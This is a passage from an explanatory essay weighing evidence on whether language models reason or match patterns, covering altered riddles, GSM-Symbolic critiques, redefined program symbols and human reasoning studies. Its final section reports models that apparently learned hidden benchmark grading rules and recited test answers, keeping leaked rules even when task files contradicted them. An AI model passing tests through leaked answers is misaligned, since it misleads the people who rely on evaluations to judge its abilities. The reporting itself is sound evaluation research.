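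The other rule is for translating between two invented languages that use the same verb endings for different tenses. The ending "-qw" marks the past in one and the future in the other, so a model that copies it changes "Mary spoke to her mother" to the future tense. The prompt for this rule does include one finished word, for "John's grandfather", which the model can use as a pattern for "Mary's mother".

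Qwen with thinking on sometimes matched an answer key exactly. On the rule with verb endings, all five set-ups came closer to the key than random strings did. This is weak evidence, since even an unchanged copy of the original sentence would share many letters with the key. The digit rule separated the models much more clearly. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared character sequences, the median output scored 0.65 for Qwen with thinking on, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

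Zimmerman and colleagues also averaged exact matches with closeness to the key. On this combined score, Qwen with thinking on reached 0.38 for the verb endings and 0.37 for the digits, against 0.32 and 0.18 with thinking off. The weights are the same in both set-ups, so a difference in stored knowledge can't explain the gap. Some of Qwen's failures were plainly failures of performance, because it used up its limit of 4,096 tokens on reasoning and never got to an answer. The scoring may also be slightly too strict. In the prompt, the exclamation mark attaches "directly" to the verb stem, so someone could reasonably answer 9!5 where the key has 95!, and Zimmerman and colleagues accept that other answers may be valid.

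They call their result an existence proof. They think some of the outputs require a grasp of what the instructions mean and can't be explained by surface statistics, but they do not claim to have shown reasoning or human-like understanding. Because they examined only outputs, they can't tell whether a model that failed had missed the rule or had understood it but struggled to produce such unlikely text. They also can't fully rule out earlier exposure to the rules, because in early trials ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule weeks later.

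If the shallow-pattern view were right, models would mostly fail on newly invented problems, and most of them did fail on the digit rule. Qwen's exact translations still count heavily against the strong claim, but not against the weak claim that surface statistics *often* determine the answer. The weak claim is compatible with a model that reasons unreliably.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics has provided much stronger evidence of competence. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in one attempt (Quanta Magazine). In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an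 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Their proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The model could not have found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in its training text, because no proof existed. Kambhampati's looser idea of "approximate retrieval" allows for more new text, but the proof checker Lean rejects steps that only look right. A model that could only produce plausible imitations of mathematics would not have passed a check of millions of lines.

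Sceptics can reply that the checker did much of the work. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9. Without a checker, the chance of a flawless proof is

$$0.9^{1000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-46}$$

If a checker rejects each bad step and the model retries until it succeeds, a 1,000-step task with a 10% error rate per step takes about $1000/0.9 \approx 1{,}111$ attempts. Without the checker, the same error rate makes success practically impossible. In the Apple puzzles, a single illegal move failed the whole attempt. Real projects also involve a huge number of attempts. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution.

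This reply explains why errors did not survive, but not where the good steps came from. Lean accepts any valid step, including steps that do not help prove the theorem. Something else has to choose the useful ones, and random choice would almost never produce a proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge provided some of that guidance, but also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proofs are therefore good evidence that models can reason in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about how often a model reasons correctly when nothing catches its mistakes.

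### Checked and unchecked tasks

Usually nobody checks the answer to a question like Mira's about her leave. She gets one answer, and a wrong one looks just like a right one. Zimmerman and colleagues could use Qwen's occasional exact translations as an existence proof because they had an answer key to identify them. A user given one of those 50 outputs at random could not have known whether it was exact.

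Asking several times is a poor substitute. Suppose Mira asks the assistant five times, independently, and takes the most common answer, which can only be 22 or 28. The majority is right 68% of the time if the assistant is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if the assistant is right 40% of the time. Repetition therefore helps with occasional slips but makes things worse when the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one, as it may be when its memory contradicts the handbook.

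Software can check parts of the task. It can confirm that a sentence the assistant quotes appears in the handbook, but a rule for part-time staff would also pass that test, even though it doesn't apply to Mira. The assistant could also turn the leave rules into a short program, which would do the arithmetic correctly but still give the wrong answer if the assistant had written "add 3" where the rule is to subtract 3. Similarly, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. In mathematics, that is a short step before a very long proof, whereas in Mira's case most of the task is reading the rule correctly.

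## The view that reasoning is itself a kind of pattern use

Some psychologists think people reason by matching a problem, including its particular content, to patterns they have learned. They doubt that people apply a rule in the same way whatever the subject, but both sceptics and defenders of language models tend to compare the models with an ideal reasoner who does. If these psychologists are right, a model can be sensitive to wording and still be reasoning, because people are sensitive to it too.

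*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) uses even numbers as a simple example. People who can state the rule for telling odd from even often misclassify 798 as odd, and many who classify it correctly still call it "less even" than 400. The rule depends only on the last digit, but the other digits affect people's answers. By Marcus's argument about language models, these people are not applying the rule.

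### Cards and syllogisms

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, which show D, F, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the question is which cards you must turn over to check it. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 3 could break it, but most people choose the 3 instead of the 7. Even academic mathematicians get this version right less than half the time, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) note in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. Many more people choose correctly when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The correct cards are then the beer and the 16.

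To explain this, Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* suggests that people use knowledge more abstract than particular memories but more concrete than formal logic. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn general patterns for situations such as permission, in which someone must meet a condition before doing something. Leda Cosmides proposed a special procedure for detecting cheaters in social exchange. Cosmides, quoted in Cheng and Holyoak (1989), explains that it draws attention to anyone who has taken a benefit and anyone who has not paid its cost, here the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. If Cosmides is right, the puzzle reveals little about how people reason on other subjects.

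In the 1980s, Howard Margolis proposed a view that *Connectionism and the mind* (Bechtel, 2002) summarises as "cognition as sequential pattern recognition". David Rumelhart, a pioneer of neural networks, described how a network could work this way by settling on the interpretation that best fits its input and what it has learned, without taking logical steps. This leaves the problem of how people do mathematics. Few people can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance, but people can learn to write the numbers in columns and see that 2 × 3 gives a 6 in the ones column. Writing down the 6 preserves that result while they look for the next step. Thinking mode gives a language model a similar aid.

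Lampinen and colleagues tested whether content affects language models' reasoning as it affects people's. One test used syllogisms, arguments in which two statements are supposed to imply a third. Suppose all students read, and some people who read are professors. Most people recognize that this does not imply that some students are professors. If "are professors" becomes "write essays", many people call the argument valid because the conclusion is believable. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

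The five models in the study, from Google and OpenAI, judged syllogisms more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one, as the human participants did. Both groups also tended to do better on Wason's puzzle when the rule was realistic. On very easy inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both were accurate and believability did not detectably affect their scores. Nobody had built a cheater-detecting procedure into the models, so a general learning process can produce an effect like the one Cosmides wanted to explain. This does not show that people lack such a procedure.

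The models' answers only partly resembled people's. On Wason's puzzle, people tended to choose the two cards named in the rule. The models did this less often, and more often chose a card not named in the rule, such as the F. Some of that difference depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

These models are now far out of date, but researchers still measure the effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work that found it in other kinds of logical inference. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a competition on 960 syllogisms, which penalises systems for being swayed by believability:

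$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

The content effect (CE) is how much believability influences the system's judgements. The score equals the accuracy when CE is 0 and falls to 59% of the accuracy when CE is 1. This penalty suits grounded answers as well as logic, because an assistant reading Mira's handbook has to accept its rules as given, just as someone judging a syllogism has to accept the premises, however odd they are.

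### Soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan studied reasoning about everyday cause and effect rather than logic. They wrote 433 short problems in 11 categories. Each problem has two possible answers, and many of the problems differ from one another by a single word. They tested 142 people online, who answered 55 problems each, and 46 models. Of the models, 42 were open-weight, which means researchers can download them and examine them internally.

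On average, people got 71% right, when guessing would give 50%. Some of the problems appear below in shortened form.

| Situation | Expected answer | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Soup is on the stove; Ali turns the stove on. Is the soup warmer or colder? | Warmer | 85% |
| Soup is on the table; Ali turns the stove on. Is the soup warmer or colder? | Colder | 31% |
| Ali turns the stove on and the soup gets colder. Was it on the table or the stove? | Table | 95% |
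| Ali sits in a wagon and pushes on it. Does it move? | No | 25% |

People were right about the soup on the table only 31% of the time, which is well below chance, so they were not guessing. They mostly chose "warmer", as many of the models did. Studdiford and Lupyan take this as evidence that people respond to the whole scene, in which soup and a hot stove go together, rather than working out what the stove can heat.

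Another of Studdiford and Lupyan's main examples concerns compass directions. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north. The same is true of a painting, but they suggest that a painting makes people think of a room, where they seldom think about north and south. The evidence for this is weak. People got 64% of the compass problems about distant things right and 58% of those about nearby things, and the margins of error overlap. Results for individual problems were mixed, with 65% of people right about a box to the north but only 50% right about Milwaukee. Only about 18 people answered each problem, so differences of this size may be chance.

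A follow-up gives stronger evidence that content matters. Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the object in six situations, using 16 nouns in each. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder, compared with fewer than 1% when the object was stew.

The models tended to struggle where people did. The closest match was Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google. Across the categories and the two forms of question, its preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The match was weaker on individual problems, but the frequency of the word sequences did not fully explain that match. Studdiford and Lupyan also checked whether some participants were chatbots, and found no sign of a separate group with suspiciously model-like answers.

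They then repeated the test with a second group (70 people according to their results, 49 according to their methods section). These participants looked again at the questions they had got wrong and explained their answers. They tended to repeat their mistakes and often defended them. Guessing and momentary inattention therefore can't explain all the errors.

But a person can also *understand* a question in the same unintended way twice. Speakers usually mention things because they matter, so someone who hears that Ali turned on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the soup. That person will answer "warmer" both times, for a sensible reason. Chater and Oaksford make the related point that, in reasoning experiments generally, the "right" answer comes from a theory of how people ought to reason, and that the choice of theory can be a problem.

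Some of the expected answers are doubtful even without this complication. In one problem, Ali bumps a wine glass and the wine spills on the floor. The expected answer is that the glass was on the floor, but only 27% of people gave that answer, and wine can also spill onto the floor from a table. In another, a painting on Ali's left moves further left, and the expected answer puts it on the right, which looks like a mistake in the answer key. Models and people who "fail" such problems may still have understood the situation.

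### Removing parts of the model

To find out what produces the likeness, Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside 15 models. They studied attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, though they call them "neurons". They wanted to separate heads that respond to the objects in a problem from heads that respond to its structure.

For each problem they wrote six variants. Three changed the content but left the answer alone, for example by replacing the painting with a vase. The other three changed the structure and therefore the answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south". They then estimated what would happen if the model read the original problem but one head produced the output it had produced for a variant. The measure was the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one:

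$$D = \text{logit}(\text{right}) - \text{logit}(\text{wrong})$$

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $D$ is 3, the right answer is about 20 times as probable as the wrong one. A head counted as content-sensitive if swapping its output changed $D$ more for the vase than for "south", and as structure-sensitive if the reverse was true.

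The models had both content-sensitive and structure-sensitive heads. Studdiford and Lupyan switched off increasing numbers of each kind by setting their outputs to zero, and measured how well the model's preferences still matched human accuracy. Switching off content-sensitive heads quickly weakened the match. In Gemma 4 12B, switching off structure-sensitive heads did less harm than switching off heads at random. The activity of the content-sensitive heads also predicted human accuracy better than that of the structure-sensitive heads. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people *because* they match patterns.

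The random heads in this experiment are not a fair comparison, however. They came from the whole rest of the model, while content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything the later layers compute. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show whether sensitivity to content matters or only position. Across the 15 models, switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than switching off the others. General damage would have this effect, but Studdiford and Lupyan would also expect it if everyday reasoning depends on content, since a reasoner has to know that glass breaks and soup cools.

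The results were similar on the follow-up problems, but the advantage in predicting human answers is partly built into their design. Only the noun changes within each situation, so a head that ignored the noun could not predict that people treat coffee and stew differently.

### Similar errors and similar mechanisms

The models that did best on the everyday problems made errors that matched human errors less closely. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 87%, both well above the human average. The match was closest among open-weight models that did about as well as people or somewhat worse. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that is right nine times out of ten makes few errors to compare. DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people in one way, since it wrote more reasoning on the problems that people found harder.

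The stronger models may therefore have moved away from human-like pattern matching, or they may do it better. Studdiford and Lupyan prefer the second explanation and suggest that further training taught these models to form abstractions suited to the task. This remains a guess, because they could not examine either model's internals and GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model.

Even a close match in errors would be weak evidence that people and models share a mechanism. A pupil who copies another's homework reproduces the mistakes without going through the same steps. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that language models may similarly copy human errors, because they learn from text by people who reason badly about unbelievable things. Their other explanation is that people and models both learn to rely on believability because it usually helps, since people mostly meet believable situations and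 models mostly have to predict believable text. The two explanations predict similar errors but describe different processes. The errors also don't always match. In an experiment with altered riddles, people and models erred in opposite directions.

The soup problem shows one such limit. Most people were wrong about the soup on the table, but 95% were right when asked the reverse question, where the colder soup had been. The obstacle test that Firestone describes would suggest that they had understood the situation. Gemma 3 27B, another Google model, got both questions wrong, so it shared people's error on the first but not their ability to answer the second. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent abstract causes, and point out that people can notice their own mistakes. They claim that people often don't use this ability in everyday reasoning, which is hard to distinguish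 from the view that reasoning is real but unreliable.

### What counts as a pattern

The dispute also depends on what "pattern" means. Critics who say that models only match patterns usually mean shallow patterns. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) that patterns can be much more abstract. They replaced most of the meaningful words in ordinary texts with nonsense and asked models to translate the result. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair".

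Because a model might recognise famous texts, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also used an American football report on the day it came out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that a player had made "88 receptions for 884 yards" and that a team was offering a one-year deal for $12 million, but it got the team names wrong. The nonsense version kept the numbers, the word endings and small words such as "for" and "the", which together were enough to suggest football. The model was certainly using resemblance to earlier text, but it can't have been matching the nonsense words, which it had never seen.

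If patterns can be this abstract, some of them are hard to distinguish from rules. With the altered handbook, which takes 3 days off Mira's leave, the assistant could use any of these patterns:

- Employees like Mira usually get about 28 days.
- Long service adds to the basic allowance.
- The answer is the basic allowance, changed in whatever way the text says.

The last one gives the correct answer, 22, and would also work for a handbook with different numbers or a stranger rule. Most people would call using it "applying a rule". If it counts as a pattern too, then saying that a model or a person matches patterns rules out almost nothing.

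On this view, the useful questions are which patterns a model has learned, how abstract they are, and what determines which one it uses in a given case, all of which experiments can address. A pattern is more abstract if the answer stays correct through more changes of name, number and subject. A model that has learned an abstract pattern may still not use it. Chinchilla, one of the older models that Lampinen and colleagues tested, strongly favoured believable answers on the easy inferences, but got nearly all of them right when the prompt included a few worked examples. Its weights had not changed, so the examples must have brought out an ability it already had. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned a way to select between competing responses, and other researchers have looked for the components that determine whether a model relies on context or memory.

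A single word can also affect which pattern a model selects. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave OpenAI's o3 a nonsense version of a post by someone wondering whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. Its first translation got many details wrong. When they changed the invented place name "Splud" to "Netherlands", the translation came very close to the original, except that it had beef instead of bacon. In Mira's altered handbook, the familiar phrase "five years of service" could instead lead a model to select the wrong pattern.

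## Problems that look familiar but have been changed

Tests with altered problems measure how often a familiar phrase leads a model to the wrong answer. They are easy to write, but their results are hard to interpret because a small change can also make a problem harder or less clear.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the study of school arithmetic that Marcus cites, *GSM-Symbolic*. Developers often compare models on GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 word problems, so those problems may have ended up in training data. The researchers turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. The 5,000 new problems need the same steps as the originals.

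Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the originals than they typically did on the new versions. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied from one set of 100 new problems to the next. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

In a harder test, each problem had an extra clause that did not affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered the accuracy of every model tested, in one case by more than 65%. Several models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues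 suggested that models copy the steps of similar problems in their training data, and that those problems seldom contain unnecessary information.

Critics first questioned the statistics. As ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out, scores vary by chance even if a model's method never changes. If a model solves each problem with probability $p$, the number it gets right in a set of $N$ problems has a standard deviation of

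$$\sqrt{N p (1-p)}$$

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new problems. At that accuracy, chance alone would give scores on sets of 100 problems a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Across 50 such sets, the best and worst scores would typically be about 17 points apart, slightly more than the actual gap.

The average was lower on the new versions by more than chance explains, possibly because their numbers are larger. One original problem involves 62 toys, while its template uses totals between 100 and 500. The same post estimated that if Phi-3.5-mini set up that problem's three sums perfectly, it would get them right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template, and for Llama 3 8B the difference was less than one point.

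Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked both points on 20 of the original models. For each model they fitted an equation of this form:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 \gamma + u, \qquad \gamma = \sum \log_{10} n$$

$P$ is the chance of a correct answer, $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u$ adjusts for how hard the template is. $\gamma$ is the sum of the logarithms of the numbers $n$ in the problem, so it grows by about 1 with each extra digit. If $\beta_1$ is still negative with $\gamma$ in the equation, the model does worse on new versions for some reason other than the size of the numbers.

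Without $\gamma$, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, and including $\gamma$ accounted for half of those changes. The other models may still have got slightly worse, since small drops are hard to detect when each model attempted only 100 original problems. But the evidence for a general decline is much weaker than it first appeared.

A different objection to the kiwi problem is that a reader might assume the small kiwis don't count, since the problem mentions them. The same objection applies to the soup on the table. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun from March 2026, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, whose accuracy had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0% in the original study. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude wrote 945 new ones, and accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked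 the clauses and judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant, such as a remark that four of the boys in a problem have sisters among the girls. On those problems, accuracy fell by at most two points, which could be chance.

The result for GPT-4o is especially informative because the model was the same as in 2024 and only the clauses had changed. However, the check may have made the models look too good. A model that is likely to use a clause may also label it ambiguous, so an AI checker could remove the problems that AI models are most likely to get wrong. Claude Opus, used as a second checker, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the drops were again too small to distinguish from chance. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 original problems, and among the models it covers, only the older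 GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problems contained irrelevant text. The drops of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how current models handle school arithmetic.

### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. These changes make the usual method wrong, whereas a school problem with new numbers still needs its usual method.

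In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick explanation because Monday is one night after Sunday. In another riddle, the answer to "What has keys but can't open locks?" is a piano. When "can't" is changed to "can", the answer is a locksmith.

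Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, for a total of 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses, and its grades agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of them. Under the main scoring, any answer that resolved the problem counted as correct. A model could even say that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday in the altered version, provided that he left on the day Monday. In a separate experiment, 100 adults each solved three real and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

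The last column of the table shows the share of real riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the opening words.

| | Real riddles right | Altered riddles right | Real riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
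| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

On average, the models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles than on the real ones, so the changes did not make the riddles harder, at least for people. By the earlier algebra, the 34-point drop means that the models relied on resemblance to the real riddles at least 34% of the time. The minimum is 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

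The models' mistakes tended to fit the shallow-pattern view. In 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can look for a trick without giving the original riddle's answer, and Fascendini and colleagues did not count how often models gave that answer. The models also adjusted somewhat to the changes, looking for a trick in 83% of their responses to real riddles and 50% of their responses to altered ones. People adjusted much more, from 63% to 12%.

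People tended to take questions literally. This habit accounted for 57.6% of their errors on the real riddles, but it suited the altered ones. The difference between people and models is therefore partly a difference in habits, though people were also better at telling when theirs was wrong.

The comparison on the real riddles is unfair to people, because the researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew a riddle, while the models had memorised many of the riddles. The researchers tested the models' recall by giving them the first 40% of each riddle's words and asking them to continue. The models that recited more riddles also solved more of them. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. That drop in odds would reduce a 50% chance of solving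 an altered riddle to 43%.

The pattern would fit models sometimes retrieving the old answer. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 51 points higher on the altered ones. Evidently, a model that has memorized a riddle can still detect a change to it.

Some of the altered riddles are odd questions. One describes a girl reading an open book that she is holding, and asks how she is using it. Asking how something ordinary is "possible" also hints at a trick, so looking for one is understandable, but people saw the same hint and mostly ignored it. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), an earlier study of altered puzzles, tried to avoid this problem by rewriting open questions to have only one valid answer, for example by offering two choices.

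The most important limitation is that none of the 5,400 responses used thinking mode, according to Fascendini and colleagues. They switched it off explicitly only for Qwen, whose longer responses kept timing out, and left the other models on their default settings. The results therefore describe quick answers with a sentence of explanation, which left the models little room to check whether the riddle was the familiar version. They may not hold for answers that use thinking mode. In the experiment with invented languages, thinking mode doubled another Qwen model's score on the digit rule.

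### Programs with redefined symbols

Riddles test whether a model follows a remembered question. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether models follow the remembered meaning of a symbol. Their test, PLSemanticsBench, gives a model a program and a full set of formal rules for what each symbol does. Some versions of the rules swap familiar meanings: "+" with "-", "*" with "/", "<" with ">", and so on. The rule for "+" then becomes

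$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 - v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma \rangle \rightarrow v_3}$$

The part above the line is a condition, and the part below gives the result when the condition holds. Here $\sigma$ stands for the current values of the program's variables. The rule therefore means that wherever the program contains $v_1 + v_2$, the computer subtracts. A short program of this kind might be:

```
int x;
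int y;
x = 7;
y = (x + 2);
while (y < 3) {
    y = (y + 1);
}
```

With the usual meanings, `y` becomes 9. Since 9 is not less than 3, the loop never runs and `y` stays at 9. With the swapped meanings, `y` starts at 7 − 2 = 5, and the loop runs while `y` is *greater* than 3. Each pass subtracts 1, so `y` goes to 4 and then 3, where the loop stops. The correct final values are 7 for `x` and 3 for `y`. Programmers do meet cases like this, because Python, C++ and several other languages let them redefine "+".

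Another version of the rules replaces the usual symbols with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that rarely appears in training data. Each letter has the ordinary meaning of the symbol it replaces, so the program computes the same thing as before. A model has to learn what the letters mean from the prompt, but it has no previously learned meaning to override.

The models had three tasks: to give the final values of the variables, to list the rules that apply in a program whose variables stay the same until the last step, and to write out a trace with every rule and intermediate value. A multiple-choice test beforehand showed that most of the models could read the notation almost perfectly.

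The table shows the percentage of correct answers on short programs written by people. The first four models were not trained to reason before answering, so their scores on the first two tasks come from prompts that asked them to work step by step.

| Model | Final values: usual symbols | Final values: swapped | Final values: unfamiliar | Rules: usual | Rules: swapped | Full trace: usual | Full trace: swapped |
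|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 2 | 48 | 50 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77 | 8 | 56 | 64 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 3 | 56 | 69 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 2 | 38 | 57 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 81 | 2 | 40 | 57 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 79 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 | 34 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 92 | 85 | 18 | 16 |
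| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 93 | 65 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 92 | 83 | 20 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 25 | 25 |

DeepSeek Llama 70B found the final values for 58% of the programs with unfamiliar symbols but only 2% of those with swapped symbols. It could often apply rules it had just read when the symbols had no usual meaning that conflicted with those rules. Swapping also changes what a program computes, which may make some programs harder. But Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of the swapped programs right, so most of them can't be very hard.

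These results fit the view that models can reason but do so unreliably, with one exception. If that view is right, models should fail less often when they have more room to work. Working step by step raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 29% to 75% with the usual symbols, but with swapped symbols its score went from 4% to 3%. The model presumably used the old meanings in its written steps too. The models trained to reason scored anywhere from 2% to 97% with swapped symbols.

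Scores also depended on how the prompt stated the rules. Those in the table come from a notation with fairly large steps. When Thimmaiah and colleagues made the same symbol swap in the finer-grained notation shown in the rule above, QwQ's score for final values was 7%, down from 71%.

Even the best models had trouble with longer programs that contain nested loops. The short programs have a median of 19 lines, and their loops typically aren't nested. The longer ones are computer-generated, with a median of about 800 lines and loops nested six deep. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% for final values with the usual symbols and 26% with swapped ones, while GPT-5-mini scored 51% and 14%.

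Nesting can't fully explain the difficulty, because the generated programs are also far longer, their variables depend on one another in many more ways, and they typically enter loops only one deep when they run. An intermediate set of programs, which an AI model translated from competition solutions, helps narrow down the cause. These programs run for about as many steps as the generated ones (a median of 180 against 190), but they have only about 100 lines and little nesting. Gemini scored 94% on them with the usual symbols and 85% with swapped ones, so the number of steps was not the main difficulty. Following the right path through long, complicated code seems to have been harder.

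Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, used an easier task in which a model only had to judge whether a program would run or stop with an error, and name any rule it broke. If `*` and `/` are swapped, for example, `12 * 0` stops the program because it divides by zero, while `12 / 0` is harmless. Open coding models still did especially badly when the symbols had new meanings, so having to write long answers can't fully explain their poor performance.

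Newer models have the same weakness to very different degrees. In *A2RBench* (2026), a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, replacing the original symbols with others lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 17.7 points for GPT-5.

### Coding agents and leaked tests

Changes to familiar tasks also affect coding agents, which work on whole software projects. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, takes 89 tasks from a coding benchmark called DeepSWE, changes their requirements or starting code (for example, by requiring lowercase file names), and updates the tests that check the agent's work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported a rerun with two recent models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% of attempts at the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

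The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points have the same weakness as the early arithmetic results, because an extra requirement can make a task harder for anyone. Testing human programmers would have provided a useful comparison, as testing people did for the riddles.

Some models have apparently learned parts of the tests. In Terminal-Bench, another test for agents, hidden programs grade the agent's work by rules it can't see. An audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, described in the same paper, found that Kimi K3.1's output included such rules in 23.3% of its attempts, as if they were part of its instructions. The output of the previous version, Kimi K3, never did. When the auditors edited a task file to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 kept applying the original rule.

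The rerun found possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and in 1 of 63 for K3. In one task, which was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give similar ranges, so this example is weaker evidence of leaked tests. The difference between the two versions of Kimi is harder to explain without a leak.

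The clearest evidence comes from base models, which have only had their initial training on text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes giving these models a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them continue generating text after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their official answers, including a typing error. It reproduced 80.1% of the test problems in GSM8K, the source of the arithmetic templates, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%.

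If every leaked problem counts as wrong, ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91% to 17%. That is a lower limit, because the model might have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them. A model can also remember a test question without writing it out in this experiment, so finding few leaked problems doesn't prove that its training data were clean.

### Remembered questions and general habits

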